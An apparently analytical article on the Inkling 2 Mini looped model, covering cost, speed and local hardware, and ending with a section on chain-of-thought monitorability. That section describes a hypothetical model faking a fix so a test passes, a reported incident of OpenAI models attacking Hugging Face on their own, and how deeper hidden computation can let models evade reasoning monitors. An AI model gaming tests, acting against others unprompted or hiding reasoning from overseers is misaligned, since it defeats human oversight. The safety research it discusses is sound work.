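$$5.4 \text{ billion} \times 152{,}000 \approx 0.82 \times 10^{15}$$

For Qwen, a dense model:

$$27 \text{ billion} \times 110{,}000 \approx 2.97 \times 10^{15}$$

By this measure, Qwen3.8 27B needs about 3.6 times as much compute as the Mini. Counting each of the Mini's 3.4 billion distinct weights once would raise the ratio to 5.7 but leave out the second and third passes.

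Artificial Analysis itself gives a ratio of only 2.8. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the lowest ratio the unrounded values could give is about 3.5. Neither the announcement of the Mini's results nor the index's list of tests and weights explains it.

Nanbeige4.3-33B has 33 billion parameters and writes about 158,000 tokens per task, so by the round figures it uses 6.4 times as much compute as the Mini to generate its output. Artificial Analysis puts the ratio at about five. Its published ratios for Qwen and Nanbeige are both a little over a fifth lower than the round figures imply, so the discrepancy probably comes from the number used for the Mini. Artificial Analysis may have used about 7 billion active parameters, or about 196,000 tokens per task, but it has published neither figure for the Mini. The safest conclusion is that the Mini uses roughly a third of Qwen's compute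 to generate its output.

This estimate leaves out the extra attention compute that long texts require. If "tokens" means only output tokens, as the announcement suggests, it also leaves out the compute for processing input. Agents read far more tokens than they write, as the costs show.

### Where the cost comes from

Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $0.59 for the Mini and $3.53 for Qwen. It based the Mini's figure on Thinking Machines' prices of $0.50 per million output tokens, $0.15 per million input tokens, and $0.015 per million cached input tokens.

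At those prices, the Mini's 152,000 output tokens cost less than eight cents:

$$0.152 \times \$0.50 \approx \$0.08$$

The remaining $0.51 must be the cost of input. It would buy 3.4 million tokens if none of them came from the cache, or 34 million if all of them did. The Mini therefore reads at least 22 times as many tokens as it writes.

The input is so large because a model keeps no memory of its own between one request and the next. Each time an agent runs a command, the program around the model sends the whole conversation again with the new result at the end. Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000. After $n$ steps, the model has received

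$$10{,}000\,n + 2{,}000 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. This comes to 322,000 tokens for 14 steps and 4.7 million for 64 steps. The number of steps has risen less than fivefold, but the input has grown more than fourteenfold.

A larger Qwen model changed in almost exactly this way. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task on a test of office work, up from 14 for its predecessor, and its input grew 15-fold.

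Caching makes these long conversations cheaper because the service keeps the KV cache between requests and processes only the new text. In the 64-step example, only 136,000 of the 4.7 million input tokens are new. At Thinking Machines' prices, the input would cost about $0.70 without caching and $0.09 with perfect caching.

So the cached price can matter more than the output price that companies usually advertise. ModelIndex's *Qwen3.8 27B API Pricing & Speed* listed prices from 20 companies hosting Qwen in mid-October 2026. Alibaba, the model's developer, charged $0.425 per million new input tokens, $0.085 for cached ones and $2.55 for output. At those prices, input for the same 64-step conversation would cost about $0.44, five times as much as with the Mini.

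If Artificial Analysis used Alibaba's prices, Qwen's output cost $0.28 per task and its input cost $3.25, more than six times what the Mini's input cost. Alibaba charges 2.8 times as much as Thinking Machines for new input and 5.7 times as much for cached input, so price explains only part of the difference. Qwen must also have processed more input, or a smaller share of it came from the cache.

Other companies charge much less to run the same Qwen weights. Tenstorrent, the cheapest host on the list, charged $0.02 for new input, $0.009 for cached input and $0.50 for output. If a Qwen task used the amount of input implied by Alibaba's prices, with the same share cached, it would cost between $0.21 and $0.40 on Tenstorrent, compared with $0.59 for the Mini.

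This estimate has weaknesses too. Tenstorrent had cut its prices that same day, and it runs Qwen in a 4-bit format that might lower the score. But the estimate shows that the sixfold gap depends on the providers' pricing as much as on the models. The Mini's weights are open too, so other companies could undercut Thinking Machines.

### Time per task

The Mini takes 9.0 minutes per task and Qwen takes 38.2. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines* explains that these times are the number of output tokens divided by the speed at which a hosted service delivers them. They imply about 281 tokens per second for the Mini and 48 for Qwen. The Mini is nearly six times as fast per token but only about four times as fast per task, because it writes more tokens.

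These times don't include running tools. If an agent runs a ten-minute test suite, the user waits those ten minutes with either model.

Speed varies as much between hosts as price does. ModelIndex measured 55 tokens per second for Qwen at Alibaba, which is close to the speed implied by Artificial Analysis's figures, and 263 at DekaLLM. At the higher speed, Qwen would write its 110,000 tokens in seven minutes, two minutes less than the Mini needs. But ModelIndex tested with short answers, and a host may not maintain that speed through a long task.

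Comparing the Mini with Inkling 2 Small is fairer, because Thinking Machines hosts both models and they generate about the same amount of text. Inkling 2 Small takes 28.5 minutes per task, 3.2 times as long as the Mini, and uses 3.1 times as many weight activations per token. The lab may assign different numbers of chips to the two models, but the similar ratios suggest that the Mini is faster largely because it does less computation per token.

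### How the Mini compares with other models

The Mini scores 20, well above the much larger first-generation Inkling models but far below the best closed models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI rank above it.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
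|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 | 9.0 min |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 | 38.2 min |
| Inkling (xhigh) | 12 | Not given | $1.35 | 10.7 min |
| Inkling-Small | 13 | 37,000 | $0.20 | 5.3 min |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 150,000 | $1.18 | 28.5 min |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | Not given | $0.15 | Not given |

Artificial Analysis places the Mini on the frontier for both total and active parameters, which means no open-weight model it has tested scores higher with fewer parameters.

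The Mini is harder to recommend as a paid online service. Inkling 2 Small costs twice as much per task, an extra $0.59, but scores 11 points higher. The cost doubles because Thinking Machines charges exactly twice as much for each kind of token and the two models use similar numbers of tokens. The Mini is still the better choice when speed matters more than quality.

GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, scores eight points higher than the Mini at a quarter of the cost. It is priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The output price is the same as the Mini's, and the input price is a third lower. If Luna used as many input tokens as the Mini and got the same proportional discount for cached text, its input alone would cost $0.34 per task. It actually costs $0.15 per task in total, so it probably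 takes fewer steps or uses fewer input tokens per step.

A low token count doesn't guarantee a low cost either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort writes about 31,000 tokens per task, a fifth as many as the Mini, but costs $10.02.

For work that can go through an outside company's servers, Luna is therefore cheaper and better on this index. A company that has to keep its code on its own machines can't use Luna, because OpenAI hasn't released the weights.

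## Running the model on a Mac or a DGX Spark

Inkling 2 Mini runs on Apple-silicon Macs with at least 32 GB of memory, but its speed depends on the chip and the software. Independent testers have measured between 30 and 83 tokens per second on Macs, and up to 112 on the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark. Artificial Analysis measured about 281 tokens per second on a hosted service.

### Memory

On a Mac, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, which has to hold the model, macOS and every open program. The model's weights take up about 20 GB. By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the pool. On a 24 GB Mac that is at most 18 GB, too little for the weights. On a 32 GB Mac it is 21 to 24 GB, which leaves room for a modest KV cache.

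Running the model in 24 GB of memory would leave little to spare. According to RigBase's *Apple M3 Max 40-core 128GB (oMLX oQ4e + MTP)* (2026), a 4-bit copy of the model on an M3 Max Mac needed 18.0 GB with a 1,000-token prompt and 19.7 GB with a 4,000-token prompt, and total memory use peaked at 22.45 GB.

The size of the KV cache depends mainly on the global layers, which keep entries for the whole text. The Mini probably runs a global layer eight times per token. Suppose each of those runs stores eight sets of keys and values, as in the first Inkling, with 128 numbers per key or value (a common size) and two bytes per number. One token then needs

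$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 8 \text{ runs} = 32{,}768 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. The other 40 layer runs are local and keep only the last 512 tokens, which takes less than 0.2 GB however long the text is.

| Length of text | KV cache at 16 bits | KV cache at 8 bits | Weights plus cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | About 21 GB |
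| 1 million tokens | 33 GB | 16.5 GB | 53 GB, or 36.5 GB with the 8-bit cache |

If all 48 layer runs were global, the 16-bit cache for a million tokens would take up almost 200 GB.

These sizes may be too high, because the Mini is much smaller than the first Inkling and may store fewer sets. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) allows a rough check. In one of its setups, two RTX 3090 graphics cards with a total of 48 GB ran a 4-bit copy with a context of up to 458,752 tokens. The weights need at least 15 GB, which leaves at most 33 GB for the cache, or 72 kilobytes per token. The estimate of 33 kilobytes per token is well below that.

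The full context therefore doesn't fit on a 32 GB Mac. A 48 GB MacBook Pro might barely hold it with an 8-bit cache and no other apps open. The standard DGX Spark has 128 GB, and a user called Tech2wild ran a 949,953-token prompt on one, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Mini*. The machine processed the prompt at 598 tokens per second, so the first word of the answer took about 26 minutes to appear. A 200,000-token prompt took two minutes.

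### How memory bandwidth limits speed

A model handles a request in two phases, and Willison explains why different parts of the machine limit them. While processing the prompt, the software can put many tokens through a layer together. It reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so the limit is how fast the chip can calculate. While writing the answer, the model produces one token at a time and needs all its active weights for each. The chip then spends most of its time waiting for data. The limit in this phase is **memory bandwidth**, the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second:

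$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{data read per token}}$$

Thinking Machines uses this formula in its speed charts, assuming a bandwidth of 614 GB/s and 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each. For the Mini, it gives

$$\frac{614}{5.4 \times 2} \approx 57$$

tokens per second. Qwen3.8 27B has to read all 27 billion of its weights for each token, so its limit is 614 ÷ 54, or about 11.

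The Mini's figure uses 5.4 billion weights instead of 3.4 billion because the chip has to read the looped weights again on every pass. A graphics processor can keep some recently used data in an on-chip cache, but the cache holds only tens of megabytes, and one pass through the twelve looped layers uses roughly 900 megabytes. By the time a token returns to layer 7, the weights of later layers have replaced layer 7's weights in the cache. Running layer 7 three times in a row would avoid this, but its second run needs the output of layer 18. The router may also select different experts on the next pass, and the chip would have to fetch those from memory anyway.

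The lab's figure of 614 GB/s is the memory bandwidth of Apple's M5 Max. The MacBook Pro in the flight demonstration had an M5 Pro, which has half that, 307 GB/s. The Apple news site Apfelpatient reports 153 GB/s for the basic M5, and Apple doubles the bandwidth at each step up the range. The DGX Spark has 273 GB/s, so its memory is slightly slower for writing answers than that of the MacBook Pro in the demonstration.

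Real limits are higher than the lab's chart suggests, because the Mini's weights mostly take up 4.5 bits each, not 16. The chart's assumption puts all the models on the same footing. With the formats in the released file, one token requires about this much reading:

| Part of the model | Weights read | Format | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in layers 1–20 (44 layer runs) | 2.8 billion | NVFP4 | 1.58 GB |
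| Experts in layers 21–24 (4 layer runs) | 0.3 billion | MXFP8 | 0.26 GB |
| Attention and other parts of the layers (48 runs) | 0.9 billion | BF16 (assumed) | 1.88 GB |
| Everything outside the layers | 1.4 billion | BF16 (assumed) | 2.80 GB |
| Total | 5.4 billion | | 6.52 GB |

The second and third passes account for about 1.8 GB of this, so looping lowers the speed limit by a little over a quarter.

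The total is probably too high for text, because the image component (0.6 GB) isn't used and the software needs only one row of the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers for each token. If that table is as large as the output step, the chip skips about another 1.1 GB and reads about 4.8 GB per token. The table below therefore gives a range for the Mini. For Qwen, it assumes a copy with 4.5 bits per weight throughout.

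| Chip | Bandwidth | Mini, 16-bit | Mini, as released | Qwen3.8 27B, 16-bit | Qwen3.8 27B, 4.5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 57 | 94–128 | 11 | 40 |
| M5 Pro | 307 GB/s | 28 | 47–64 | 6 | 20 |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 25 | 42–57 | 5 | 18 |

The Mini's advantage over Qwen shrinks from fivefold at 16 bits to two- or threefold with compressed weights, because the Mini keeps its attention weights and vocabulary tables at high precision. These limits leave out the KV cache, which adds more data to read as the text gets longer.

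### Speculative decoding

**Speculative decoding** can let a machine exceed these limits by processing several tokens each time it reads the weights. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together, much as it processes a prompt. Thinking Machines includes a draft model with the Mini, of a type called DSpark. Hugging Face says it uses little memory.

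*Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand D N, 2026) describes a typical setup. The draft model proposes seven tokens, and the Mini computes its own probabilities at every position in one run. The software accepts the proposals in order until the first rejection, then adds one token from the Mini. Each step therefore yields one to eight tokens.

The usual acceptance rule keeps the Mini's probabilities exactly the same. If the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the Mini gives it $p$, the software accepts the token with probability

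$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The plane fell through the". The draft model gives "runway" a probability of 80% and "ground" 20%, while the Mini gives them 60% and 40%. The draft model proposes "runway" 80% of the time, and the software accepts three-quarters of those proposals, so "runway" appears 60% of the time. The software replaces the rest with "ground", which the draft model underrated. "Ground" therefore appears 40% of the time, 20% as a replacement and 20% as an accepted proposal. These match the Mini's own probabilities, so a bad draft model slows down the answer but doesn't make it worse.

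The gain depends on how often the Mini agrees with the draft. If it accepts each proposal with probability $a$, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per step is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^7 = \frac{1 - a^8}{1 - a}$$

This comes to 2.0 tokens for $a = 0.5$ and 4.2 for $a = 0.8$. Code tends to be easier to guess than prose because much of it follows fixed patterns.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from speculative decoding than dense ones, because different tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, the eight tokens in a step would use about 52 of the 128 experts in a layer, compared with eight for a single token. The chip would then read two and a half to three times as much data per step. If bandwidth were the only limit, a step that yields two tokens would be slower than ordinary generation, and one that yields four would be faster. In practice,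 the penalty is smaller because nearby tokens often share experts and the fixed overhead of running each layer occurs only once per step. It still makes sense to propose fewer tokens when the draft model is unsure.

DSpark has made other models much faster. Liquid AI, which makes small language models, reports speedups of up to 2.87 times on local devices with unchanged output quality. According to Nvidia's figures in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026), DSpark raised the average speed of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a 64 GB DGX Spark from 73.3 to 108.5 tokens per second on a general test, and from 73.4 to 126.9 on programming exercises.

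### Measured speeds

RigBase collects speeds that people have measured on home hardware and links each one to the original report. Several of its Mac results come from public test sessions in oMLX, a program for running models on Apple chips. The user pratikgx tested a Mac mini with the same M5 Pro chip as the demonstration laptop. Tech2wild published the DGX Spark results on GitHub, and Anand D N's machine has the same chip, the GB10. The developer IndrasMirror published results for an RTX 4090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

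| Machine | Weights | Speculative decoding | Prompt (tokens) | Tokens per second | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini, M5 Pro | 4-bit | No | 512 | 30.0 | pratikgx |
| Mac, M4 Pro | 4-bit | Yes | 1,000 | 40.6 | oMLX session |
| Mac, M3 Max | 4-bit | Yes | 1,000 | 59.5 | oMLX session |
| Mac, M3 Max | 4-bit | Yes | 4,000 | 74.5 | oMLX session |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 8-bit | Yes | 4,000 | 83.4 | oMLX session |
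| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 8-bit | Yes | 32,000 | 56.2 | oMLX session |
| DGX Spark | As released | Yes | 200,000 | 47.2 | Tech2wild |
| DGX Spark | As released | Yes | 950,000 | 18.4 | Tech2wild |
| GB10 machine | Not given | Yes | Not given | 101 | Anand D N |
| RTX 4090 | Experts as released | No | 8,000 | 57.0 | IndrasMirror |

The M3 Max was faster with the longer prompt, even though more text means more work. RigBase suggests that the model accepted more of the draft tokens for that prompt. Differences of this size between two rows may therefore reflect the prompt more than the machine.

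The M5 Pro result is the most useful for checking the theory because it doesn't involve a draft model. At 30 tokens per second, the Mac mini reached between half and two-thirds of the limit for the released weights. The comparison is approximate because the 4-bit copy that pratikgx used stores the weights a little differently. Each token took 33 milliseconds, and reading the weights should take 16 to 21 of those. The remaining 12 to 17 milliseconds, spread over 48 layer runs, come to roughly 0.3 milliseconds per run.

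Some of that time is overhead. Every layer run consists of many small operations, and the software has to start each one on the graphics processor. A layer can't start until the previous one has finished, and the chip can't fetch a layer's experts until the router has selected them. Looping doubles the number of layer runs, so it also doubles these delays.

IndrasMirror's results also suggest that memory bandwidth isn't the main limit on speed. The RTX 4090 has more than three times the M5 Pro's bandwidth but ran the Mini less than twice as fast. Shrinking the weights from 22.9 GB to 13.9 GB raised the speed only from 57 to 59.7 tokens per second, much less than it would have if bandwidth were the main limit.

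Better software can remove much of the overhead. RigBase lists a single RTX 3090 at 152 tokens per second with a modified version of llama.cpp and no draft model. The 3090 is an older card with slightly less bandwidth than the RTX 4090. On the GB10, Anand D N got about twice the speed of Tech2wild's DGX Spark setup by adjusting the speculative decoding, grouping operations so that the chip could start them together, and changing the code that runs the experts. At 101 tokens per second, the GB10 can read at most 2.7 GB per token, so it must have produced several tokens each time it read the weights. Two other setups reached 105.5 and 112 tokens per second on the same test.

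An AI agent can do some of this tuning. In *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*, Rogge (2026) describes giving a coding agent an afternoon to speed up the Mini on a large workstation card. Over 46 valid test runs, the agent raised the speed from 136 to 190.6 tokens per second.

The Mini's least favorable comparison comes from the first day, on an RX 9070 XT, an AMD card with 16 GB of memory. A 3-bit copy of the Mini ran at 20.8 tokens per second and a 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B ran at 25.6, according to RigBase. The bandwidth formula predicts that the Mini should have been much faster. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an unlooped mixture-of-experts model, ran at 142 on the same card, so the card could run such models quickly. The Mini was most likely slow because llama.cpp's support for it was new and slow on AMD hardware.

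EXO Labs, which makes software for running models locally, worked with Thinking Machines and reported much higher Mac speeds of 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max and 210 on an M5 Ultra. RigBase points out that EXO Labs didn't state the compression or text length, and that the software wasn't yet public. The claims are physically possible with speculative decoding, but 210 is two and a half times the best independent result on that chip. For processing prompts on the M5 Ultra, EXO Labs reported 3,620 tokens per second, which is much closer to the independent measurement of 3,225.

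For short requests, even the slower Macs generate text faster than most people read. Agent work takes longer. Inkling 2 Mini generated an average of 152,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. That would take about 85 minutes at the Mac mini's 30 tokens per second and 25 minutes at the GB10's 101, plus the time to process input and run tools. Running several requests at once increases the total tokens per second, because each read of the weights serves all of them. Anand D N measured 195.7 tokens per second across four requests.

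### Compressed copies

Computers with less memory can run a more heavily compressed copy. Unsloth offers a range of these and compares each with its own lossless 24 GB copy.

Unsloth uses two measures. **Top-token agreement** is how often both copies give the highest probability to the same next token. **Mean KLD** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares their full sets of probabilities, using the same formula that measures the gap between teacher and student in distillation.

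| Copy | Size | Mean KLD | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD-Q4_K_XL (recommended) | 17.63 GB | 0.0107 | 98.0% |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 15.73 GB | 0.0109 | 97.7% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 13.63 GB | 0.0174 | 96.3% |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 11.66 GB | 0.0269 | 94.7% |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 8.49 GB | 0.0726 | 90.6% |
| UD-IQ1_S | 7.76 GB | 0.0911 | 89.4% |

A mean KLD of 0.0107 means the copy gives about 1% less probability, as a geometric average, to the tokens the reference would choose. The 8.49 GB copy gives them 7% less.

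The copies mostly disagree where two tokens are almost equally likely, such as "big" and "large", and either may be fine, so 98.0% agreement doesn't mean that 2% of answers are wrong. But the most likely token differs about once every 11 tokens for the 8.49 GB copy, compared with once every 50 for the recommended copy. In a long coding task, the 8.49 GB copy will therefore differ more often on something important, like a file name or a minus sign. Neither measure shows how many tasks a copy can still complete.

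The recommended copy is less than 3 GB smaller than the official file, because the lab had already stored most weights in 4 bits. The 15.73 GB copy loses almost no more quality and is a sensible choice for a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Quality falls faster below 4 bits. The smallest copies let people try the model on a 16 GB machine, but a smaller model with less compression might do better there.

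### Programs that can run the loop

A program written for ordinary transformers runs each layer once, so to run the Mini it needs new code that sends tokens back from layer 18 to layer 7 and keeps separate cache entries for each pass. According to TrustList's summary of the model card, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama support the Mini.

The first two mainly serve models on Nvidia hardware. Rogge reported on 25 November that both supported the Mini only in their nightly builds, which are test versions published daily. Their instructions were for Nvidia's data-centre chips, so owners of other cards might have to adapt them.

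Llama.cpp runs on Macs, ordinary processors and most graphics cards. It uses the GGUF file format, and the groups ggml-org and AtomicChat released GGUF copies of the Mini on launch day, according to Local Model Watch's *Inkling 2 MiniのGGUF版が公開、1Mコンテキスト対応のMoEマルチモーダルモデル* (2026). To run the Mini, llama.cpp must support its looped layers and 4-bit scale factors. Unsloth provides a ready-made version that supports both, and explains how to build one from a proposed change to llama.cpp.

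Unsloth's Hugging Face download page, *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, also lists the desktop apps LM Studio and Jan. An older installation of either app may not load the model until the app's developers add the new code.

Ollama is probably the easiest choice on a Mac. One command downloads the 20 GB file and starts a chat. Ollama also has a separate version for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips.

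### The flight-simulator demonstration

In the Mini's most public test, Thinking Machines' researchers ran it on a plane, using a MacBook Pro in airplane mode so the model couldn't use a server or search the web. It built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. Most of the lab's video plays at 15 times normal speed, which makes the model look much faster than it was, but a timer shows the real time.

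The timing is plausible. At pratikgx's 30 tokens per second, the model could write 9,000 tokens in five minutes, enough for several hundred lines of code and some reasoning, and it could write more with the draft model. Visitors to the lab's page can play the finished simulator on a desktop computer, so they can judge the result without relying on the video.

The demonstration shows that a laptop can hold the model and run it offline fast enough for a small project. The lab chose the task and published one success, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such requests fail. It was also a short job on an empty project. To work on an existing program, the laptop would first have to process far more text. At the 921 tokens per second measured on the M3 Max, 100,000 tokens of code would take nearly two minutes, and probably longer, since processing slows down as the text grows.

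## Whether the model's reasoning can still be monitored

Looping lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, though still much less than the largest models can. Without writing any reasoning, Thinking Machines Lab's variable-loop model can answer questions that take a person about 37 seconds when it uses three passes, and 16 seconds when it uses one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figure is about three minutes. The lab also found that the chain of thought stayed readable as it added passes. But readable reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, and outside tests of another looped model suggest that this problem can get worse with many passes.

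### Why looping could make monitoring harder

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and looks for signs of trouble. Suppose Inkling 2 Mini is asked to fix a flight simulator in which a plane falls through the runway, and it writes that the easiest way to pass the test is to keep the displayed altitude above zero. A reader would know the fix is fake before looking at the code.

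Monitoring works because models need the text as scratch paper. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one step. A model therefore has to write out any plan that is too long for one run through its layers, and an overseer can read what it writes.

With more passes, a model can work out a longer plan in one run. If the altitude trick takes 30 layer runs to work out, a model with 24 has to write part of it down, while a model with 48 may not need to. The second model's chain of thought might contain only "update the altitude code". This could happen even if nobody trained the model to hide anything.

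Korbak, Balesni and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they called monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The paper's many co-authors came from competing AI companies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. They asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Thinking Machines published monitoring results with the Mini, which is consistent with that request.

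### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

A public dispute about whether looped models' reasoning can be monitored began on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, which was released two days later. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

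*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Investigators had few ways to reconstruct the attack other than reading the models' chains of thought. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and using many more passes.

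OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. But Raschka points out that Pachocki did not mention loops, and that his statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks Astra is very likely looped but treats this as unconfirmed.

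OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka describes the drop in monitorability reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as small and mostly linked to shorter, less informative reasoning, while others call it substantial. OpenAI hasn't said that looping caused the drop, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

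Raschka mainly argues that looping doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, as more ordinary layers would, and the model can still write as much as before. Artificial Analysis measured long outputs from Inkling 2 Mini, which contradicts Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer.

Raschka adds that stronger models have always needed less text. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

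This is a good defence of looping but not of monitoring. If every improvement lets models do more between tokens, models without loops will also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months after the dispute, supports this. Its researchers found that models do more without written reasoning when they are better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

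draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches a similar conclusion and wants all leading labs to publish how the two abilities move together. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

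Better prediction may not fully explain the decline in Astra's monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for the earlier trend in capabilities to explain, so something else must have changed. That could be looping, or the training text may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

### How much can happen between two tokens

Inkling 2 Mini has a hard limit on how long a chain of hidden steps can be. Each token goes through 48 layer runs, and then the software has to choose the next token before the model can continue.

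The KV cache doesn't raise this limit. During a token's 30th layer run, attention can use earlier tokens only as they were when they entered their own 30th run. Information can move from one token to another this way, but each further step still takes another layer run. The longest chain of steps that doesn't pass through a readable token is therefore 48, however long the text is.

Other designs have no such limit. Raschka describes the full-bandwidth transformer, in which the model combines each new token with the final list of numbers from the previous token. Hidden results can then pass from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next. With 48 layer runs per token, a 1,000-token answer could contain a hidden chain of 48,000 steps. In a test on a one-billion-parameter model, this design shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without making the answers worse, but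 the reasoning was no longer shorter after the model had learned to follow instructions.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring models by the length of these hidden chains. Ordinary transformers, even much larger ones, score far lower than designs that carry hidden results through a whole text. By this measure, Inkling 2 Mini belongs with ordinary transformers, since it has no more layer runs per token than the unlooped Inkling 2 Small.

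Written reasoning can be far longer than the computation behind a single token. A 1,000-token chain of thought takes 48,000 layer runs in sequence, but it produces a token that an overseer can read after every 48. The model has to use this text for long reasoning.

The limit depends on someone keeping the number of passes low. The variable-loop model kept improving at serial reasoning up to ten passes. Adding passes to a finished model is also much easier than adding layers, which would require new training. This is why Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Kahn, wasn't reassured by OpenAI's restraint. He wants an industry standard with technical specifications, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

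### The no-chain-of-thought time horizon

Depth is the number of steps available to a model, but the model may not use them well. The **no-chain-of-thought time horizon** measures what the model can do with those steps without writing any reasoning. A model with a horizon of 37 seconds correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person 37 seconds, though the model itself may need only a fraction of a second.

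*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, describes how to measure what a model can do without written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

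The researchers then needed to know how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some questions and ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a question that takes a person time $t$, $H$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. If $H$ is 40 seconds and $b$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of ten-second questions, 50% of 40-second questions and 20% of those that take 160 seconds.

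| Model | Horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Variable-loop model, 1 pass | 16 seconds |
| Variable-loop model, 3 passes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |

GPT-5.5, which came out before the reports about looping at OpenAI, has a horizon nearly five times as long as that of the variable-loop model at three passes. Ward and colleagues also measured the horizon in tokens, and found that GPT-5.5 can do tasks without writing out its reasoning when the older model o3-mini needs at least 1,500 tokens of reasoning for them.

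The figure for Astra is much less certain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it between eight minutes and an hour, because the model did so well on the longest tasks that the existing questions could no longer measure it properly. The upper end assumes that Astra would fail every question in a harder set that doesn't exist yet. One reader called this unreasonable in the comments, arguing that Astra's success doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer, so it may have no well-defined horizon.

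Other tests show that Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it out. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that it is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that chain several facts together. Greenblatt, quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), wrote that it seems to solve hard competition maths problems without writing out its working.

Going from one pass to three made the variable-loop model's horizon 2.3 times as long. Ward and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, so the two extra passes, which add no weights, gave an improvement equivalent to roughly 15 months of progress at that rate. With three passes, the model is still more than two years behind GPT-5.5 on the same trend.

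These comparisons are rough, because a horizon depends on the questions used to measure it and the trend is uncertain: the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. The 2.3-fold increase probably also overstates the effect of looping, because a model trained only for one pass might well have a horizon longer than 16 seconds.

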